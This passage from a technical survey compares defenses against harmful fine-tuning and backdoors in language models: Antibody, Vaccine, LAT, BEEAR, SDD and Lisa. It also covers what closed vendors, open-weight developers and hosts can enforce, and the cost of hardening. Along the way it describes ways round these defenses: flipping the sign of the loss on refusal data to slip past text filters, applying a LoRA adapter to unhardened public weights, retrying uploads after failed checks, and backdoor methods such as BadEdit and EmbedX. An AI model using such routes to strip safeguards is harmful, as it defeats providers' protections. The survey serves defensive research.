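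The defense and the attack both used harmful examples from the same enriched version of BeaverTails, which made the defender's job easier. The tasks also included no harmless data that looks dangerous, such as a pharmacy's questions about overdoses. Antibody might wrongly give such data little weight.

A developer that releases its weights can use only the hardening. As Zloczower and colleagues point out, the reweighting requires provider control, so they leave it out of their analysis of open-weight defenses. The published experiments don't establish how well the hardening works alone. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts of Antibody one at a time, using GSM8K:

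| Parts of Antibody in use | Harmful score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Sharpness penalty | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Sharpness penalty and reweighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Sharpness penalty, reweighting and refusal term | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The refusal term is part of the hardening, but the results include it only in combination with reweighting. The nearest figure for a released model is 13.0 percent, for the sharpness penalty alone, which is worse than Booster's 9.1 percent in the main comparison. Antibody's low harmful scores are therefore evidence about a service that runs both the hardening and the reweighting. Zloczower and colleagues didn't include Antibody among the six defenses they attacked, so their results don't show how its hardening would hold up under prolonged training.

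### Latent adversarial training: Vaccine's calculation after tuning

Huang and colleagues list Vaccine as an alignment-stage defense and latent adversarial training (LAT) as a post-fine-tuning defense, but they write that the two have exactly the same formulation. Both train the model to keep refusing despite a worst-case shift in its activations. Vaccine does this to prepare the model for later fine-tuning, while LAT does it to remove harmful behavior the model has already learned.

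The same training could repair a model, for example one with a hidden trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write training examples that contain it. But trigger text affects an answer only by changing the model's activations, so a search over activations may find a similar change without the text. Training the model to refuse when its activations are changed this way can then weaken the trigger.

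Li and colleagues describe another repair that works this way, called BEEAR. It finds one shift that produces harmful answers across many prompts, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. BEEAR reduced the success of several backdoor attacks to nearly zero, including on types of harmful request absent from its training. A later attack, EmbedX, considerably weakened BEEAR's effect. EmbedX makes poisoned examples look statistically like clean ones inside the model.

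Anyone with the weights, an alignment dataset and the ability to train the model can run Vaccine's calculation before or after fine-tuning. A developer could run it before releasing a model, and a bank could run it on the tuned model it receives. The timing affects how much compute is needed, because a host using LAT as a repair would have to run it on every customer's model.

### Disagreements between surveys

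SDD trains the model to respond to harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. Huang and colleagues place it in the alignment stage, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) includes it among defenses that operators apply at fine-tuning time to deal with malicious updates as they happen.

SDD's method supports classifying it as an alignment-stage defense, because its training uses none of the customer's data and ends before the customer's job begins. Wang and Luan themselves write that it trains models "pre-emptively". Zloczower and colleagues also treat it as a step a defender takes before releasing the weights. A developer who followed the other classification could wrongly conclude that SDD was unusable on a model it was about to release. An operator could mix SDD's question-and-answer pairs into a customer's upload, but that would be a different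 defense.

Wang and Luan also count PEFTGuard as a fine-tuning-time safeguard. Li and colleagues put it in the post-tuning phase because it is a classifier that checks the weights of an already trained LoRA add-on for signs of a backdoor. There is also disagreement over Lisa, which Wang and Luan group with alignment-stage methods. But Lisa alternates between training on refusals and training on the customer's data, so it can't run until the customer has uploaded that data.

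Huang and colleagues classify BEA and PTST as fine-tuning-stage defenses, but Li and colleagues classify them as pre-tuning defenses. The second label is defensible because their scheme counts preparing safety data as pre-tuning work. However, the published version of BEA mixes its examples into the customer's upload, which requires control of the tuning job. When Li and colleagues tested BEA as a pre-tuning defense, they trained the model on 111 harmful requests with safe answers before the attack, without any customer data. Their results therefore apply to a somewhat different procedure from the one a tuning service would run. Both methods also depend on the prompt at serving time, which neither label reflects.

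### Defenses against attacks from other phases

Li and colleagues also ran five sets of experiments to test whether defenses from one phase protect against attacks from another. They rarely did, and their success depended on both the model's architecture and whether it had safety alignment. The main models were the base checkpoints Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and some experiments used the instruct versions of the two larger models.

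Some attacks also span two stages. Li and colleagues describe one in which a model's publisher prepares its weights so that harmful behavior appears only after a customer tunes it on ordinary data. A filter would find nothing wrong with the customer's data, and the model could also pass a safety test before tuning. Its inventors tested the attack only on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

In another experiment, the same team tested only pre-tuning defenses, this time against an attack they weren't designed for. BadEdit changes a model's weights directly, without training it on harmful examples. The team first applied Vaccine, BEA or RepNoise, then edited two layers in each model so that the trigger word "tq" would make it label a sentence as negative (SST2) or a news story as sport (AGNews).

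The table covers the three cases in which the attack had a noticeable effect on the undefended model. It gives the share of eligible examples on which the trigger produced the attacker's label. An example was eligible if the model had labeled it correctly without the trigger and its correct label wasn't the attacker's target.

| Model and task | No defense | Vaccine | BEA, with its prefix | RepNoise |
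| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SST2 | 20.7% | 40.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AGNews | 40.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, SST2 | 10.9% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

Vaccine nearly doubled the attack's success rate on one model and cut it by three quarters on another. RepNoise helped in two cases and had no effect in the third. BEA lowered the rate in all three, but on Llama-3.2-1B it raised the success rate of the AGNews attack from zero to 18.5 percent. The prefix probably wasn't responsible for BEA's good results, because the rates in the table were almost the same without it.

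These percentages are weak evidence about any of the defenses. Without a defense, the edited Llama-3.2-3B labeled only 32.3 percent of news stories correctly, and random guessing among the four topics would give 25 percent. Many of the examples used to calculate the attack's success may therefore have been lucky guesses. The attack changed sentiment and topic labels, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the defenses would have preserved refusals.

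Using small models let the team run every experiment on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory in total, but it limits how far the results apply. Earlier research on larger models found that a backdoor planted in one language worked almost perfectly in others, but this transfer failed completely in the team's tests on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A defense would have looked successful there only because there was no working attack to stop. Size isn't the only factor, since BadEdit reported near-perfect results on the older GPT-2. A vendor could reasonably take the cross-phase results as a warning against relying on one defense, but it would need to test its own models to know which attacks get through.

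### When each method runs and what it needs afterwards

When choosing a defense, it helps to know when its computation runs and what control it still needs afterwards. In the table, "nothing" means the protection stays in the weights without further action, although anyone with the weights may still be able to train it away.

| Method | Published stage | When the computation runs | Control needed afterwards |
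| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Vectors | Post-fine-tuning | Before and during the tuning job, with the vector removed at the end | Nothing |
| Panacea | Post-fine-tuning | During the tuning job, with the perturbation added at the end | Nothing |
| BEA | Fine-tuning (Huang and colleagues); pre-tuning (Li and colleagues) | During the tuning job | The secret prefix on every request |
| PTST | Fine-tuning (Huang and colleagues); pre-tuning (Li and colleagues) | During the tuning job, as ordinary training without a safety prompt | The safety prompt on every request |
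| Antibody, hardening only | Alignment | Before the customer's job | Nothing |
| Antibody, complete | Alignment and fine-tuning | Before and during the customer's job | The tuning job after hardening, then nothing |
| LAT | Post-fine-tuning | After tuning, though the same calculation can run before it | Nothing |
| SDD | Alignment (Huang and colleagues); fine-tuning (Wang and Luan) | Before the customer's job | Nothing |
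| Lisa | Fine-tuning (Huang and colleagues); alignment (Wang and Luan) | During the tuning job | Nothing |

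## What each kind of operator can deploy

Five kinds of operator could use these defenses, and each has a different part of the access the defenses require. The table shows what each could run and what it could enforce. "Serving checks" are any steps an operator takes while the tuned model answers requests, such as filtering the answers or adding a safety prompt.

| Operator | Can run | Can enforce |
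| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed vendor | Pre-training filters, hardening, tuning-stage defenses, repairs and serving checks | All of them, while the weights stay private |
| Developer that releases weights | Pre-training filters, and hardening before release | None against people who train the released weights further |
| Open-weight host that runs the whole job | Hardening of its own copy, tuning-stage defenses, repairs and serving checks | All of them on its own service, but none once a customer takes the tuned weights away or tunes the public ones elsewhere |
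| Open-weight host whose customers write the training loop | Hardening of its own copy, repairs and serving checks, but few tuning-stage defenses | The ones it can run, with the same two exceptions |
| Customer tuning on its own machines | Hardening, tuning-stage defenses, repairs and serving checks, if the developer released the checkpoints they need | None against itself, but serving checks against users who can only send prompts |

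### A closed vendor: OpenAI

A closed vendor controls every stage, so it can deploy every group of defenses. Its customers also can't download the tuned model. Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, describes this restriction as the important difference between OpenAI's service and an open-weight one. Customers can use a model tuned at OpenAI only through the company's API.

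OpenAI is now closing that service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, self-serve fine-tuning ends in three steps. On May 7, 2026, the company stopped accepting organizations that had never tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers lose the ability to create new jobs on January 6, 2027. (An email quoted by a customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum, allows jobs "through" that date, so the last possible day could be January 5 or 6.)

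Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI set a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article on a small trade site, OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from the API on January 14, 2027. Models tuned from them would then stop working about a week after the last tuning jobs. But OpenAI's own list didn't include this shutdown in early August, and the company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, so the January date is uncertain.

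After January 6, OpenAI will have no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, so it will have no uploads to filter or training loss to change. It will still hold and serve the tuned models, so it could repair them or filter their answers. Repair is useful here because an operator can use methods developed after the customer's job ran.

### A developer that releases weights: Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

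Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once people can customize the weights. The company therefore simulated an attack before release by tuning versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It then tested their abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The compliant versions gave no more help than existing open-weight models did.

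Unlike the defenses in this literature, this kind of test estimates how much harm the model could do after its refusals are gone. A developer can act on the result only while it can still keep the weights private. The result also applies only to one model at one time, and Thinking Machines expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

After release, the developer can only set rules and give advice. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users from removing safety measures to produce prohibited content, and the model card recommends adding moderation tools such as Llama Guard. Whoever runs the model decides whether to follow the policy or the recommendation.

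### A host that runs the whole job: Microsoft and Together AI

A host can check the data before a tuning job and the model after it. Microsoft described automatic checks of both kinds in its March 2025 documentation. If the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a list of the categories found, such as self-harm or violence. After a successful job, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

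Customers don't pay for a job that fails the data check. This is fair to a company that uploaded something by mistake, but it also lets a malicious uploader revise the data and try again at no charge, using the failed check as a hint about what to change. Microsoft runs the service, so it could limit the number of attempts.

Customers who fine-tune a model for Microsoft's serverless API can delete the tuned model but can't download it, so it stays behind Microsoft's serving checks. By default, Microsoft filters prompts and answers for all its hosted models except audio models. But customers can configure these filters for each deployment, so Microsoft can enforce them only as far as it restricts those changes.

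Together AI also handles the data upload, training and hosting, but it gives customers more freedom. They can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning. With LoRA, they can also set the rank (the width of the added matrices) and choose which parts of the model to train. Afterward, they can serve the model on a dedicated Together AI endpoint or download it for local use.

A customer of this service can start a new job from the result of an earlier one, according to Together AI's documentation. A host that tried to enforce hardening by allowing only 64 training steps per job would therefore have to count steps across jobs, because a customer could reach 640 steps by running ten jobs in a row.

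The other feature is the choice of starting model. In July 2025, Together AI let customers start from a model on Hugging Face if its architecture and size were close to those of a model the service supported. If a host hardened its own copy of Llama but kept an option like this, a customer could fine-tune an unhardened copy instead. To prevent this, the host would have to refuse outside models or harden each one before training.

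Other restrictions are of little use with open weights. Google restricted its tuning settings after attackers used training loss values to write prompt injections against Gemini. Together AI also reports the training loss at each step, but hiding it would achieve much less at an open-weight host, because anyone can download the original model and compute its loss.

### A host whose customers write the training loop: Tinker

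Tinker, Thinking Machines' tuning service, became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. The provider of a tuning service usually controls the training algorithm and the customer supplies only data, but Tinker gives customers much of that control.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation describes a few basic operations. The customer writes a program on its own computer and calls these operations in any order:

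1. `forward_backward` takes a batch of data and a loss function, and computes the gradients on Thinking Machines' hardware.
2. `optim_step` uses the accumulated gradients to update the weights.
3. `sample` generates answers from the current model.

The customer can write its own loss function and decide when to stop, although Thinking Machines restricts training to LoRA.

A careful customer could use these operations to alternate between training on refusals and training on its own data, as Lisa does, or to add a penalty to the loss. The host can't rely on a malicious customer to do either. Thinking Machines holds the gradients between the first two operations, before they change the weights, so in principle it could remove the part that works against safety, as SafeGrad does. But it promises to run "the exact computation you specified", so a service that edited gradients would be a different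 product.

Custom loss functions also weaken filters. Suppose a customer submits an alignment dataset. Minimizing −log p for each refusal would make the model safer, but minimizing +log p would make refusals less likely. A filter that checks only the text would miss this attack, because the responses are all polite refusals. The host would also have to inspect the loss function or test the model during training.

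Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem because the customer can sample answers from the model and score them on its own computer. The host would then see the answers and the updates but might not see the rule behind the scores.

Thinking Machines still has considerable control over what happens on its servers. It chooses which models to offer, can inspect the data that passes through, and can test or repair a saved model before serving it. Its *Service Terms of Use* allow but don't require it to monitor customers' activity and content, and allow it to suspend an account immediately for breaking the rules.

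Suspending a customer doesn't disable weights they have already exported. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how customers can export a tuned model and deploy it elsewhere, either as a complete model or as a LoRA adapter (a separate file containing the small matrices added during tuning). Customers can also publish a checkpoint for other Tinker users to load. A host that checked only the original models would miss a published checkpoint that an earlier customer had made unsafe.

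Thinking Machines is both the developer and the host of Inkling. It could harden the model during its own alignment run and give Tinker customers only the hardened version. But it also released Inkling's weights, so people can tune the model without Tinker. At Inkling's release, the company said it was still studying how tuning on Tinker affects safety behavior.

Thinking Machines could separate the two roles with a future model. Tinker's January 2026 terms bar customers from downloading the company's own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and public release, in which the provider can monitor use and revoke access. If Thinking Machines offered a private model on Tinker and also kept the tuned weights, it would be a closed vendor whose customers write the training algorithm. It could enforce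 hardening, repairs and serving checks, but it couldn't make customers use most tuning-stage defenses without changing the service.

### A customer tuning on its own machines

A bank that downloads a chat model can run every group of defenses except pre-training filters, but it can't use a method such as AsFT if the developer hasn't released the base checkpoint.

The bank can skip any of these defenses, but it may need to guard against its own employees. If its engineers tune models for other departments and keep the weights on a central server, they can impose every defense on those departments that a host could impose on its customers.

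Hardware limits who can work this way. Just running Inkling at its usual precision takes at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory (for instance, 16 Nvidia H200s). A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, which four of the newer B300s can provide. Many customers will therefore depend on a host for the largest open models, so the host's defenses have some practical effect. But an attacker with less money can choose a smaller open model or look for a host with fewer checks.

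### The same job with and without a download

Suppose a host uses LoRA to tune a released chat model on a bank's 1,000 customer complaints. The host starts from a copy it has hardened. It filters the upload, adds 100 refusals to the data, tests the tuned model and repairs it if necessary. While the model is in use, the host puts a secret safety prefix before each request and filters the answers.

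If the weights stay on the host's servers, the bank can't turn off these defenses or get an unprotected model from this host. If the host allows downloads, it can still run the same fine-tuning job, but the bank can then do what it likes with the weights.

| Defense | Weights stay with the host | Customer may download the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardened starting copy | Enforceable on the service | Not enforceable: the customer can train the hardening away or leave it behind |
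| Filtering and added refusals | Enforceable on the service | Not enforceable: the customer can train further on the deleted examples |
| Test of the tuned model | Enforceable, since the host can decline to serve the model | Enforceable only before the download, since the host can withhold the file |
| Repair | Enforceable on the service | Not enforceable: the customer can retrain the model, or sometimes subtract the repair |
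| Secret prefix and answer filter | Enforceable on the service | Not enforceable: the customer can run the model without them |

The test is the only defense that remains partly enforceable. A host can run it before releasing the file, but can't recall the file if someone later finds a trigger the test missed.

The download format also matters because a LoRA adapter contains only what the tuning job added, so any protection in the underlying weights stays with the host. For example, if a weight is 1.00 in the public model and 1.20 in the host's hardened copy, and the tuning job adds −0.05, the host serves 1.15. A customer who attaches the downloaded adapter to the public model gets 0.95, which includes the tuning change but none of the hardening.

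The adapter may work slightly worse on weights it wasn't trained with. But an honest customer could attach it to the public model instead of the hardened one without noticing, because that is the normal way to use an adapter. The host can prevent this by delivering a merged model, with the adapter already added to the hardened weights. Together AI offers both adapters and merged models for LoRA jobs.

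Added refusals and Constrained-SFT shape the adapter during training, so their effects remain when the customer receives it. Safe LoRA changes the customer's update, and a host could deliver the changed version. RESTA adds a safety direction to the model, and the customer receives that direction only if the host includes it in the file.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on models in use, finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model, but controls that a platform runs outside it can persist. Those outside controls, including checks run when the model is served, don't come with a downloaded model, whatever its format.

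### When hardening costs less than a defense for each job

An operator hardens a model once, but it pays for a tuning-stage defense in every job. If hardening costs H and saves c per job, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{H}{c}$$

jobs, rounded up. Published training times give a rough idea of N. Hardening Llama-2-7B with Booster took 1.86 hours, 1.32 more than ordinary alignment. For a developer that would have run the alignment anyway, H is the extra 1.32 hours. A host that hardens a finished chat model has no alignment run to save on, so its H is closer to the full 1.86 hours.

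For c, the table uses the extra time per job that Liu and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Defense that hardening would replace | Extra hours per job | Jobs to recover 1.32 hours (developer) | Jobs to recover 1.86 hours (host) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery | 0.05 | 27 | 38 |
| Constrained-SFT | 0.09 | 15 | 21 |
| Lisa | 0.23 | 6 | 9 |
| AsFT | 0.50 | 3 | 4 |
| SafeGrad | 1.28 | 2 | 2 |

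These figures combine two papers that used different models and training set-ups, so only their rough size is meaningful. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning can change them a lot. Lisa's 8 percent overhead with LoRA would add only 0.008 hours to the Booster paper's 0.10-hour tuning job, and a developer would need 165 jobs to recover the time spent on hardening.

Hardening becomes more worthwhile as customers upload more data. The measured jobs used 1,000 customer examples, and a job with 10,000 would take roughly ten times as long with the same number of epochs. Surgery would then add about half an hour per job, and a developer would need 3 jobs instead of 27 to make up the time spent on Booster.

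Searching for good settings can take more time than everything else. If a host tried 20 combinations at 1.86 hours each, H would rise to 37.2 hours, not counting the time to test each candidate. The host would need 162 jobs to make up that time compared with Lisa, or 744 compared with Surgery. It would also have to repeat the search for every model it offers, and customers may move to a newer model before the old one has had that many jobs.

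The formula assumes that hardening replaces the other defense. An operator that hardened a model with Booster but wanted the lower harmful scores reported for BDS would still have to run BDS in every job, so hardening would save no training time and c would be zero. Hardening would also save no time on a service like Tinker, where the host can't impose most per-job defenses, so the host's reason to harden a model would have to be the added protection.
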